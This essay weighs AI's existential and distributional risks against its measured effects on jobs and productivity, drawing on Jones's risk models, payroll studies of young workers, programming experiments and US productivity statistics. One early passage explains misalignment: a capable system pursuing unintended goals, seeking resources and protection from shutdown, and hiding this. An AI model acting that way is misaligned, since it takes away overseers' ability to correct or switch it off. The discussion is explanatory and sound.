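# Weighing AI's existential and distributional risks against its near-term economic effects

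## The two sets of concerns and the ideas needed to compare them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does mental work people used to do themselves, such as writing, programming, translating or answering customers' questions. Its economic power raises three questions. How is AI affecting jobs, wages and output now? Who would gain or lose if it became much more capable? And could such AI destroy humanity, or permanently take away people's power to shape their future?

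Payroll data and national accounts can be used to answer the question about jobs and output, at least partly. The questions about winners and losers and about humanity's survival mostly concern *transformative AI*, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do and has economic effects at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. For comparison, the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in his essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that US growth has held at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification and the arrival of the computer. At that rate, incomes double in about 35 years. Some optimists think AI could raise growth to 10% a year, which would double incomes in about seven.

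### Why many researchers think catastrophe is possible

An *existential risk* is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses the power to shape its future. One possible cause is misuse, in which people deliberately use a powerful system to cause mass harm. In slides for a May 2026 talk with the same title as the essay, Jones imagines someone using a future chatbot to design a virus deadlier than Ebola that causes no symptoms for three months. Jones argues that nuclear weapons have stayed manageable because they are so rare, and that they would not be if every person had one. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a survey of AI risks, cites a recent warning from an international group of experts that AI is already lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse.

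Catastrophe could also come from the AI system itself. Developers train a modern system on examples and reward it for results, and it may end up pursuing goals that its makers or users did not intend. This is called *misalignment*. The worry grows with capability, because money, computing power and protection from shutdown are useful for almost any goal, so a very capable misaligned system would have reason to seek them and to hide that it was doing so. *Loss of control* is the point at which people can no longer correct such systems or switch them off. Sceptics doubt that trained systems will hold long-range goals at all, that intelligence turns so readily into power, and that testing would miss the problem. Many AI researchers nonetheless take the danger seriously. In a survey of more than 2,500 of them, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, as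 Jones reports in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025).

Both the economic hopes and these fears rest largely on *agents*, AI programs that work through many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can finish by the time a skilled human would need for them. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could manage programming tasks of about 30 seconds, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, could manage tasks of three hours, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. By November 2026 the best models could finish tasks of about a human work week, and that length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, a rate of tenfold a year, Faisal reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).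 These estimates are rough: METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, was 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66, as Lee points out. The gains are also uneven. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, a job that calls for judgment and has no answer a computer can check, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

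### The economic measures

Take an economy whose output grows 3% in a year while people work 1% more hours. Its *labour productivity*, or output per hour worked, has grown by about 2%. Some of that growth may simply come from extra machines and buildings. *Total factor productivity* allows for this: it is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and its growth is whatever remains after economists subtract the growth of both. To combine the two they need weights, and the usual weights are shares of income. Suppose workers receive $60 of every $100 of income and owners of capital receive $40. The workers' 60% is the *labour share*. (Jones's slides start from a US capital share of 38.2%, so the example is close to life.) If the capital stock grew 3.5%, then combined inputs grew

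0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 3.5% = 2%,

and total factor productivity accounts for the remaining 1% of growth.

Productivity and the labour share can move in opposite directions, so a rise in output is not enough to show who gains. If an economy doubled its output while the labour share fell from 60% to 30%, workers would earn the same total as before, and the whole increase would go to the owners of capital.

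These measures don't account for the risk of death. Economists put a monetary value on that risk using the *value of a statistical life*. Suppose each of 10,000 people faces a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying and would pay $1,000 to eliminate it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Jones notes that US government agencies use figures of about that size or higher. The number describes how people trade money against small risks to themselves, and it isn't meant as the price of a particular person. Applying it to a danger that could kill everyone at once extends the method considerably.

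*Diminishing marginal utility* is the assumption that an extra dollar adds less to a person's wellbeing the richer they are. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones explains that an extra thousand dollars is worth a lot to someone poor and less to someone rich. How much less depends on the *risk-aversion coefficient*, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the consumption; if γ is 2, a quarter as much.

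Diminishing marginal utility, the assumption that extra consumption is worth less to richer people, supports *distributional weights*, multipliers that count a dollar gained by a poorer person for more than a dollar gained by a richer one. It also limits how much existential risk is worth taking for growth, since a society that is already comfortable gains less from each further rise in consumption and could still lose everything. Someone who cares more about inequality because they assume a high γ should, by the same reasoning, be less willing to risk survival for growth.

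A *discount rate* is the yearly rate at which a calculation lowers the weight of future benefits and harms. A harm a century away counts for about 37% of the same harm today at a rate of 1%, but less than 1% at a rate of 5%. The choice of rate strongly affects the case for *longtermism*, the view that effects on the far future and on people not yet born matter greatly to what should be done now. *Expected value* is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A bet with a 90% chance of winning $100 and a 10% chance of losing $500 has an expected value of $90 − $50 = $40. A person might reasonably refuse that bet if losing $500 meant losing their home, and economists account for this by averaging wellbeing instead of dollars.

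### Why the gains and the dangers come together

The main reason for economists and computer scientists to consider AI's effects on growth and jobs together with the risk of extinction is that the possibilities of great gain and great danger "are correlated". Jones made this point in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a paper that models the trade-off between growth and survival. AI that could raise living standards enormously would have to do research, make plans and act on them across many fields, largely unsupervised. The same abilities would make a misused or misaligned system hard to stop. If AI turns out to be little more than a handy office tool, both the gains and the dangers will be small.

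Comparing AI's benefits with its risks can be misleading if the two rest on different assumptions about how powerful AI becomes. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an 80% chance that AI remains an ordinary technology, with modest benefits and no risk of extinction, and a 20% chance that it becomes transformative, with vast benefits and a 10% risk of extinction. The overall risk of extinction is then 2%. It would be a mistake to treat the vast benefits as certain and weigh them against that 2%, because the risk is 10% in the only case where those benefits arrive. It would also be a mistake to weigh the 10% risk against the modest benefits of an ordinary technology, which carries no risk of extinction in this example.

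Who gains from AI belongs in the same calculation. AI that could do most work might leave many people with little to sell, since most of them live by selling their labour. It would also make the economy extraordinarily rich, so there would be an enormous amount to redistribute, as Jones points out in the slides, but that wealth would not guarantee that anyone redistributed it.

Jones offers the correlation as a judgement about what seems most likely, and no data set establishes it. It is also looser than it first sounds, because some of the danger could come well before most of the wealth. In the 2026 essay, Jones describes production as a chain of tasks in which the weakest link limits the whole. Software makes up about 2% of US output, so even unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer, according to the slides. Large gains will come only once AI has taken over nearly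 all the links, but an attacker needs to break only one. A system that is excellent at software engineering and mediocre at everything else could add little to growth and still help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### One research agenda

Economists have begun to treat these questions as parts of one subject. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) has the fullest list, with research questions grouped under nine "grand challenges". According to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a writer on innovation, the agenda defines AI as transformative if it raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average. If the average were 1% a year, the threshold would be 3% to 5%.

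| Grand challenge | One of the questions under it |
|---|---|
| Economic growth | What will be the main bottlenecks? |
| Innovation | How much of scientific discovery will AI automate? |
| Income distribution | Will AI displace most workers, or will demand for labour rise in some areas? |
| Decision-making power | Will one AI system dominate, or a few, or many? |
| Geoeconomics | How will AI change the balance of power among states? |
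| Information flows | What would encourage people to produce reliable information? |
| Safety risks | How do the costs of making AI safe compare with the economic benefits? |
| Human well-being | What would give life meaning if machines did nearly all the work? |
| Transition dynamics | How can societies prepare for shocks such as sudden mass unemployment? |

Income distribution and safety appear here as the same kind of problem, to be studied with the same tools. The safety questions are about costs and incentives: what a developer gains by being careful, and how markets or rules could reward care. This approach leaves the engineering problem of alignment to others, and it still needs an estimate of the danger from another source.

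Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek then edited *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026), a book of papers from a conference held at Stanford in September 2025 by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation. Its sixteen studies fall into five parts: the foundations of the subject; markets and firms; labour and human welfare; information and knowledge; and policy. Several address who gains from AI. Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton show how workers in countries that import AI could lose their jobs and also pay monopoly prices for the technology. Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which people still have some work but the labour share falls towards zero. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood ask how governments could raise money once they can no longer tax wages. Benjamin Jones argues that physical experiments and regulatory approval would slow innovation even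 with unlimited machine intelligence. Only the closing chapter, by Charles Jones, is mainly about existential risk, and in it he considers how much to spend on reducing that risk.

According to the editors' introduction, the conference organisers asked contributors to suspend disbelief and assume the arrival of something like a "country of geniuses in a data center". The phrase comes from Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, and refers to millions of systems as able as the best human minds and working 10 to 100 times faster. The chapters therefore work out what would follow if such AI existed, and are not evidence that it will exist or that it will come soon.

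### What leaves a record and what does not

Researchers can measure AI's present effects using payroll records, output statistics, and experiments that give an AI tool to some workers but not others. These data have gaps, and Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz argue in the NBER volume that GDP misses much of what AI does, including free digital services and improvements in quality. But more data can correct a mistaken estimate of these effects within a few years.

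Misuse also leaves records. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, which draws on incident reports collected by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, finds that cases of cyberattacks and fraud are numerous, growing rapidly and supported by strong evidence. Such incidents show that people will use AI to do harm, but they are much weaker evidence about an engineered pandemic, which would require different skills and materials. On the distribution of gains, economists have long series on wages and the labour share, but all of those data come from economies that ran on human work, so economists need a model to estimate how gains would be distributed in an economy that did not.

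There is no data series for human extinction. In *Existential risk from transformative AI* (2024), the economist Jakub Growiec discusses how to quantify risks that have never materialised. The lack of past disasters offers little reassurance, because the systems that people fear would be new. Researchers therefore rely on a mixture of models, expert surveys, forecasts, asset prices and argument, and the inputs may be little more than guesses. Jones tried yearly extinction risks of 1% and 2% in *The A.I. Dilemma* and called both values "completely made up". Such a model can't establish how dangerous AI is, but it can show how much depends on the answer. In Jones's model, raising the risk from 1% to 2% is enough to turn a case for using the technology into a case for stopping at once.

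## What payroll and labour-force records show about jobs

Studies of AI and jobs usually start from *AI exposure*, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist. For example, economists at the ifo Institute in Munich estimate the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could do at least twice as fast with no loss of quality (Hahn, *KI und Arbeitsmarkt*). Painters and forestry workers score low, and software developers and administrators score high.

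An occupation with a high exposure score may lose jobs or gain them. If AI lets an accountant serve twice as many clients, a firm could keep half its accountants, or it could cut its prices and attract so many new clients that it needs more accountants. *Displacement* means that people lose jobs, or never get them, because AI has taken over the work. Payroll records don't show why a firm decided against hiring someone, so researchers compare occupations with high and low exposure and look for a difference that emerged after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

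### The gap among young American workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) made the best-known comparison of this kind in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, first published in August 2025 and revised a year later. They used records from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million US workers. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, using GPT-4's ratings of individual tasks, and split them into fifths.

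The sample showed no sign of widespread displacement across workers of all ages. Employment grew by about 6% overall between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But for workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of people the same age in less exposed ones, compared with 15% below in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

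To get the 19%, take only the workers aged 22 to 25 and set their number in November 2022 to 100 in each group of occupations. By June 2026 the two most exposed fifths had fallen to about 89, while the other three fifths had risen to about 110. Had the exposed group kept pace, it too would have reached 110, so it was 21 short:

(110 − 89) / 110 = 19%.

Employment in the exposed occupations therefore fell by 11%, and growth in other occupations accounts for the rest of the gap. That growth nearly offset the fall, so total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9%.

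The calculation assumes that exposed jobs would have grown by 10% without AI, which nobody can check directly. It can also count one person twice. Suppose each group would have had 100 young workers, but five people take less exposed jobs instead of exposed ones. The exposed group then has 95 workers and the other has 105, a shortfall of almost 10%, although nobody is out of work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switched between the groups, but that doesn't show which first jobs newcomers would have chosen without AI.

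The gap comes mainly from hiring. Among young workers, hiring rates in exposed and less exposed occupations diverged after 2022. The rate at which they left or lost jobs fell in both groups, and at least as much in the exposed one. Base pay changed little, but the salary data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the well-paid occupations where exposure is highest.

Part of the evidence that AI is the cause comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether the AI does a task for the user (automation) or helps the user do it. In occupations where automation was one standard deviation more common, employment at ages 22 to 25 grew by about 10 percentage points less. The difference was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and close to zero after 40. Where AI more often helped users do the task, employment of workers over 40 grew slightly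 faster. One proposed explanation is that AI replaces codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks, which is most of what new graduates bring to a job, and makes know-how gained through practice more valuable. The evidence for the claim about codified knowledge is weak, because the pattern is no longer statistically significant after accounting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees.

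### How much of the gap AI explains

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive facts, not as estimates of AI's causal effect. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, several of which also mattered after 2022. US interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Remote work had spread, and the pandemic had disrupted education. The researchers tested these explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in each respect. The table shows the difference in employment growth at ages 22 to 25 between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, in percentage points.

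| What the comparison holds constant | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Accounting for interest rates makes little difference to the gap, and excluding technology firms or computer occupations does not eliminate it. Accounting for education reduces it by half or more. Of the four estimates that account for education, only the −9.1 differs significantly from zero, and only by a lenient test.

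The education result is hard to interpret. Holding education constant removes part of AI's own effect if AI replaces knowledge that people acquire at college, but it rightly removes a rival cause if the pandemic left graduates with weaker skills. These explanations are hard to separate with this data because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. However, among occupations with few graduates, employment still fell in the most exposed ones and grew in the least exposed, which is evidence against education being the whole explanation.

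The timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline in junior hiring to AI. Harvard economist David Deming told OPB (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026) that the decline began about six months before ChatGPT's release, and he suspects remote work is a cause. The New York Fed, part of the US central bank, also found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young workers' unemployment.

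In payroll records, young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. By November 2022 the fall had roughly reversed the pandemic boom, and the exposed occupations then lost about another 17 points. A correction of the boom should have stopped in late 2022, so something else has to explain the later decline. AI is a good candidate, but so is a lasting change in how firms train people who work from home.

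The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's clients, which are larger than the average American firm. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll sample but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with a margin of error that included zero. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where the government survey shows young workers in exposed jobs doing much better than others. Revised survey weights account for some of this. The gap looks real in white-collar business, but it would be a mistake to apply the 19% figure to the whole economy.

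Estimates that compare workers within the same firm, to remove the effect of firm-wide hiring slumps, point in the same direction. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that these estimates became more sensitive to the choice of method after the team improved its data.

### Why other records give different answers

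Fairlie and Wu (2026) measured a different outcome, unemployment, in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US rate, to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in education. Unemployment in this group runs nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers. They then subtracted the change among older graduates, and separately the change among young people without degrees, to remove whatever was affecting everyone. Neither comparison showed a significant rise. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two points but didn't change the conclusion.

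This result is compatible with the payroll gap. A graduate who fails to find a programming job and takes a restaurant job counts as employed in the household survey. In the payroll comparison, the same person is missing from the exposed group and may be counted in the other one. Fairlie and Wu were also looking for a jump in 2026, and a slow decline that began in 2023 would already be present in most of the earlier summers. Still, their result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has kept graduates from finding any work. They too found some link between unemployment in 2026 and remote work. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years for young Americans with and without degrees, although the graduates are considerably more likely to work in exposed occupations.

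Hiring rates for young Canadians fell less in jobs that AI could more easily take over than in jobs with low exposure to it, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. The Statistics Canada study, from October 2026, compared the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. For employees aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell from 3.2% to 3.0% in the more exposed jobs and from 4.0% to 3.3% in the less exposed ones. Someone who looked only at the exposed jobs could mistake a wider slump in hiring for an effect of AI.

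In coding-heavy jobs, the Canadian hiring rate fell more, from 2.5% to 1.9%. But it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so most of the decline since then came before ChatGPT. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, thinks firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, an earlier paper by Mehdi and Frenette (2026), named population changes and trade tensions with the United States as further complications. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations have had more trouble finding work relative to others, but it dates the change from 2019.

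In Germany, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen among young workers but risen overall. The ifo Institute's new indicator, published in November 2026, covers 140 occupations. Since the third quarter of 2022, full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed occupations has dropped by 14%, from about 279,000 to 239,000, according to Reuters' *Ifo* (2026). Total employment in those occupations rose by 1.8%, while in the least exposed it fell by 6.4%. The 14% is an absolute fall, so it should be compared with the American 11%, not the 19%. The ifo researchers say it could partly reflect a smaller generation or young people studying for longer.

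Data from France and Switzerland offer some support for the entry-level story. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, October 2026), reports that since late 2022 hiring of young people on permanent contracts has fallen more in exposed occupations. Fewer contracts are also ending, much as in the American payrolls. However, total employment is no different at firms that report using AI intensively than at other firms. In Switzerland, Klaeui and Siegenthaler (2026) found that the number of registered jobseekers rose by up to 27% more in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones. By contrast, Norway's complete employment register shows no solid evidence of displacement at ages 22 to 25, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers*. The Norwegian data stop in March 2025, but the American gap was already large by then, so the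 early cut-off can't fully explain the different result.

Results also depend on whether researchers sort jobs by exposure to AI or by actual use. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working life, grouped occupations in the 27 member states by how much workers really use AI. Its September 2026 findings, as reported by the news site Infobae (2026), are evidence against displacement. Among newly hired people aged 15 to 29, the share entering high-use occupations rose from 27.7% in 2019 to 30.3% in 2025. The hiring rate for that age group fell from 17.9% in 2022 to 15.9% in 2025, but the rate for people aged 30 to 49 fell slightly more in proportion, from 10.2% to 8.9%. An age band this wide could hide worse results for people just leaving university. The European Commission, by contrast, found that growth in exposed sectors between 2022 and 2025 was slower for people aged 20 to 29 (2.4%) than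 for those aged 30 to 54 (6.2%).

Measures of AI use are also hard to interpret, because firms choose whether to adopt it. A European Central Bank study found that firms making significant use of AI were about 4% more likely to take on staff, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026). AI may have helped these firms grow, or firms that were already growing may have had the money to adopt it. Exposure scores avoid this problem because a firm can't choose the scores of its occupations, but an office that has automated its bookkeeping gets the same score as one that has never tried.

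None of these records suggests that AI has reduced total employment in any country. Several suggest that there are fewer entry-level openings in jobs where AI can do a beginner's tasks, but it is still unknown how much of that decline is due to AI. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) similarly concludes that the period is still too short, and firms' use of AI still too modest, for studies to establish a total effect.

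### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Layoff counts seem to avoid the problem of identifying a cause, since the employer names one. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 announced layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counted 142,393 in the first eleven months of 2026, or fewer than one per thousand US employees. Employers cited market and economic conditions more often than AI.

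Challenger's monthly count of AI-related job cuts swung from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. The swings must reflect a few large announcements or changes in what companies choose to say, since AI's abilities did not fall in the autumn and then recover. Blaming AI can make an ordinary cost cut look like modernisation. Fairlie and Wu quote the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who regards AI as a convenient scapegoat for downsizing. Other employers may have reason not to disclose AI's role in their cuts.

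Firms may also not make the cuts they announce. More seriously, these tallies leave out hiring freezes and jobs left unfilled when someone quits. If the payroll studies are right that firms adjust mainly through hiring, layoff counts miss most of the adjustment. They also leave out jobs that AI creates. Goldman Sachs estimates that US employment in data-centre construction has grown by 319,000 more than the wider construction trend since 2022. Subtracting this figure from the layoff count would be meaningless, because the two cover different periods and measure different things.

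### What the records can say about transformative AI

The relative comparisons depend on having a group of workers whom AI has barely affected. If AI cut employment by 40% in every occupation, the measured gap between exposed and less exposed workers would be zero. Economists would then have to watch economy-wide measures, such as the number of people in work, the labour force participation rate (the share of adults who are working or looking for work) and the labour share of income.

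Today's steady job totals are weak evidence about such a future because many firms have barely begun to use AI. Goldman Sachs, drawing on a Census Bureau survey, estimates that 25% of US business establishments use it. In France, two-thirds of firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI in early 2026, but mainly in support functions, according to Genre and Parpais, and they expect a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

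AI's effect on a job can also change direction. While AI does only part of the work, better AI can make the person doing the rest more valuable. Once AI can do all of it, the person adds nothing. Employment in an occupation could therefore hold steady or even rise until shortly before it falls, and nobody could predict the turning point from the earlier trend. Low exposure to AI also offers limited protection. Clemens Fuest, ifo's president, warns that robots may automate manual jobs in metalworking, shops and nursing care that now look safe.

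Hiring fewer junior workers could cause trouble well before that. Each firm may save money by relying on AI and experienced staff, but, as Fuest points out, someone has to train the next generation. If AI stalls at its present abilities, there could be a shortage of skilled people in ten years. If it keeps improving, firms may never notice the shortage, and most of the harm will fall on the young people who missed a first job.

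Employment records are only indirect evidence about the risk of extinction. Displacement across many unrelated occupations would be a warning sign that AI had become broadly capable. A lack of displacement would be much weaker evidence of safety, because some of the danger could come well before the large economic effects.

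## What workplace experiments and national accounts show about output

Employment can hold steady while each worker produces more, so job records are a poor measure of what AI adds to output. Experiments measure that directly, but only for particular tasks at particular firms. National accounts cover the whole economy but don't separate AI's effect on output from everything else that affects it. Economists therefore have to estimate AI's economy-wide effect from the experiments, using assumptions about how widely the results apply.

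### Experiments in customer service and programming

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond published the best-known field study in 2025, although the AI in it was several years old by then. They followed technical-support workers at a software company as it introduced an assistant that read customers' messages and suggested replies. Some workers got the tool months before others, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. They measured productivity mainly by the number of problems resolved per hour. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports that productivity rose by 14–15% on average and by 34% among novices. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on generative AI, reports that an early version of the study covered 5,179 workers and that the most skilled gained little. Novices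 probably gained more because the assistant passed on the better workers' habits to them.

AI's apparent benefit can depend on which outcome a study measures. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, where AI help improved how workers dealt with customers but not how well they resolved problems. AI help also disrupted the work of the top performers.

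In programming experiments, AI's effect on output has ranged from large gains to a loss. Developers in a laboratory experiment finished a small, self-contained JavaScript task 55.8% faster with an AI assistant. In field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large firm, those with AI completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained most. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) cites these results alongside a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which AI slowed programmers down.

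*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes that trial. The researchers measured time because they distrusted counts of completed tasks, since a programmer with an AI tool may split the same work into more pieces. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude models from late 2024 and early 2025.

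In a trial with programmers, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The margin of error ran from 2% to 39%, so the trial is better evidence that AI did not help these programmers than of the exact size of the slowdown. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists the researchers consulted had predicted a cut of 39%. The slowdown may be specific to experts working on large, demanding projects they already know well. The misjudgement matters more widely, because many claims about AI and productivity rely on people's own estimates of how much time it saves them.

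The loss has probably since turned into a gain. From August 2025, METR (2026) ran a second trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both margins of error include zero, but METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

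Leaving out tasks that AI speeds up can make the measured saving too small. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. The true saving is 20%, but if the programmer keeps two of the four out of the trial, the measured saving is 12.5%. Some programmers refused to take part in the study, partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not say how long a task had taken. METR considers the data very weak evidence about the size of the improvement and is redesigning the study.

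Surveys avoid these problems, but respondents may again misjudge their own gains. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers in spring 2026, and the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. They estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, although the programmers in METR's first trial, which began a month earlier, were working more slowly with AI and didn't notice. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about that result.

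People have begun to use AI in ways that few of these experiments cover. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. More than 10% of users manage at least three agents at once at some point each week. The typical employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as much AI text per month in June 2026 as in November 2025. The amount of text measures use rather than output, since a lawyer may generate many drafts of a single contract.

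*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* notes that earlier economic studies all tested tools that complete code or hold a conversation. One exception is a trial at Alibaba in August 2024, described in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026). For 17 days, 302 customer-service workers supervised an AI system that handled suitable chats itself, while 345 others handled every chat on their own. The workers earned the same for a chat whether they or the system handled it. An employer who expected the arrangement to last might pay less, so a short trial can't show who would keep the gains. The comparison ended with the trial because Alibaba gave the system to everyone the next day.

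### From single tasks to the whole economy

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used results like these to produce the best-known estimate of AI's effect on total factor productivity, published in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). The estimate relies on a version of *Hulten's theorem*, in which cheaper tasks raise total factor productivity by roughly their share of GDP multiplied by the average cost saving. For instance, if bookkeeping makes up 2% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper, the gain is 0.2%.

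For AI, Acemoglu assumed that about 20% of tasks are exposed to it and that firms could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years. That makes 4.6% of the economy. Early experiments, including the customer-support study, suggested savings of about 27% on labour. Labour is only part of what a task costs, so the saving on total cost is smaller, about 14.4%. Multiplying the three gives

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066,

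or 0.66% more total factor productivity after ten years, which is less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu suspects that even this is too high. The experiments mostly covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success, and AI may save less on harder ones. Allowing for that brings the estimate below 0.53%.

All three inputs now look out of date. The 20% comes from ratings made in 2023, before AI could work through long tasks by itself. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, and may be a poor guide to the cost of using language models. The savings figure comes from tools that suggested text to a person who did the rest of the job. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applied Acemoglu's framework to more recent studies of what AI can do and what firms save by using it. It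 projected that AI would raise productivity by about 1.5% by 2035, more than twice Acemoglu's estimate.

Because the inputs multiply, doubling all three would raise the estimate eightfold, to 5.3% over ten years. That is about 0.5% a year, far below the illustrative 3% to 5% threshold for transformative AI. Within this framework, transformative growth would require AI to take over most of the economy's tasks and make them much cheaper. Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, so it becomes unreliable for changes that large.

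The main objection to Acemoglu's calculation is that it values doing existing tasks more cheaply but leaves out new products and faster research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the paper claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but sets aside the most important ways AI could change it. Someone using the same method for electricity in 1900 could have estimated the savings on gas lamps and steam engines, but not the value of refrigerators or computers. Faster research could matter even more than new products because it can raise growth every year. If it added half a percentage point to annual growth, the economy would be about 5% larger after ten years, several times the gain Acemoglu estimated.

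Acemoglu responds that the estimate covers only ten years, and that revolutions in science are unlikely to have large economic effects so soon. Benjamin Jones's argument that physical experiments and regulatory approval would slow innovation supports this view. The objection still shows that 0.66% is not an upper limit on what AI could do, but supporting a particular higher figure would require evidence on how much AI speeds up research and how soon the results reach the market.

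### What US productivity figures show

Official statistics show an improvement in productivity over the 2010s. The figures below, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), measure output per hour in US business outside farming, which is about three quarters of the economy.

| Period | Growth in output per hour (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2 |
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5 |
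| 2019 to 2026 | 2.2 |
| 2023 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 3.2 |
| 2025 | 2.3 |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 |

Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, as output grew by 3.7% and hours worked barely changed. An annual rate projects one quarter's pace over a full year, so it exaggerates short-lived swings. The 2.1% rise over the whole year is a better guide. Productivity growth since 2019 has only returned to its average since 1947, and the best recent year was 2024, before AI agents came into wide use.

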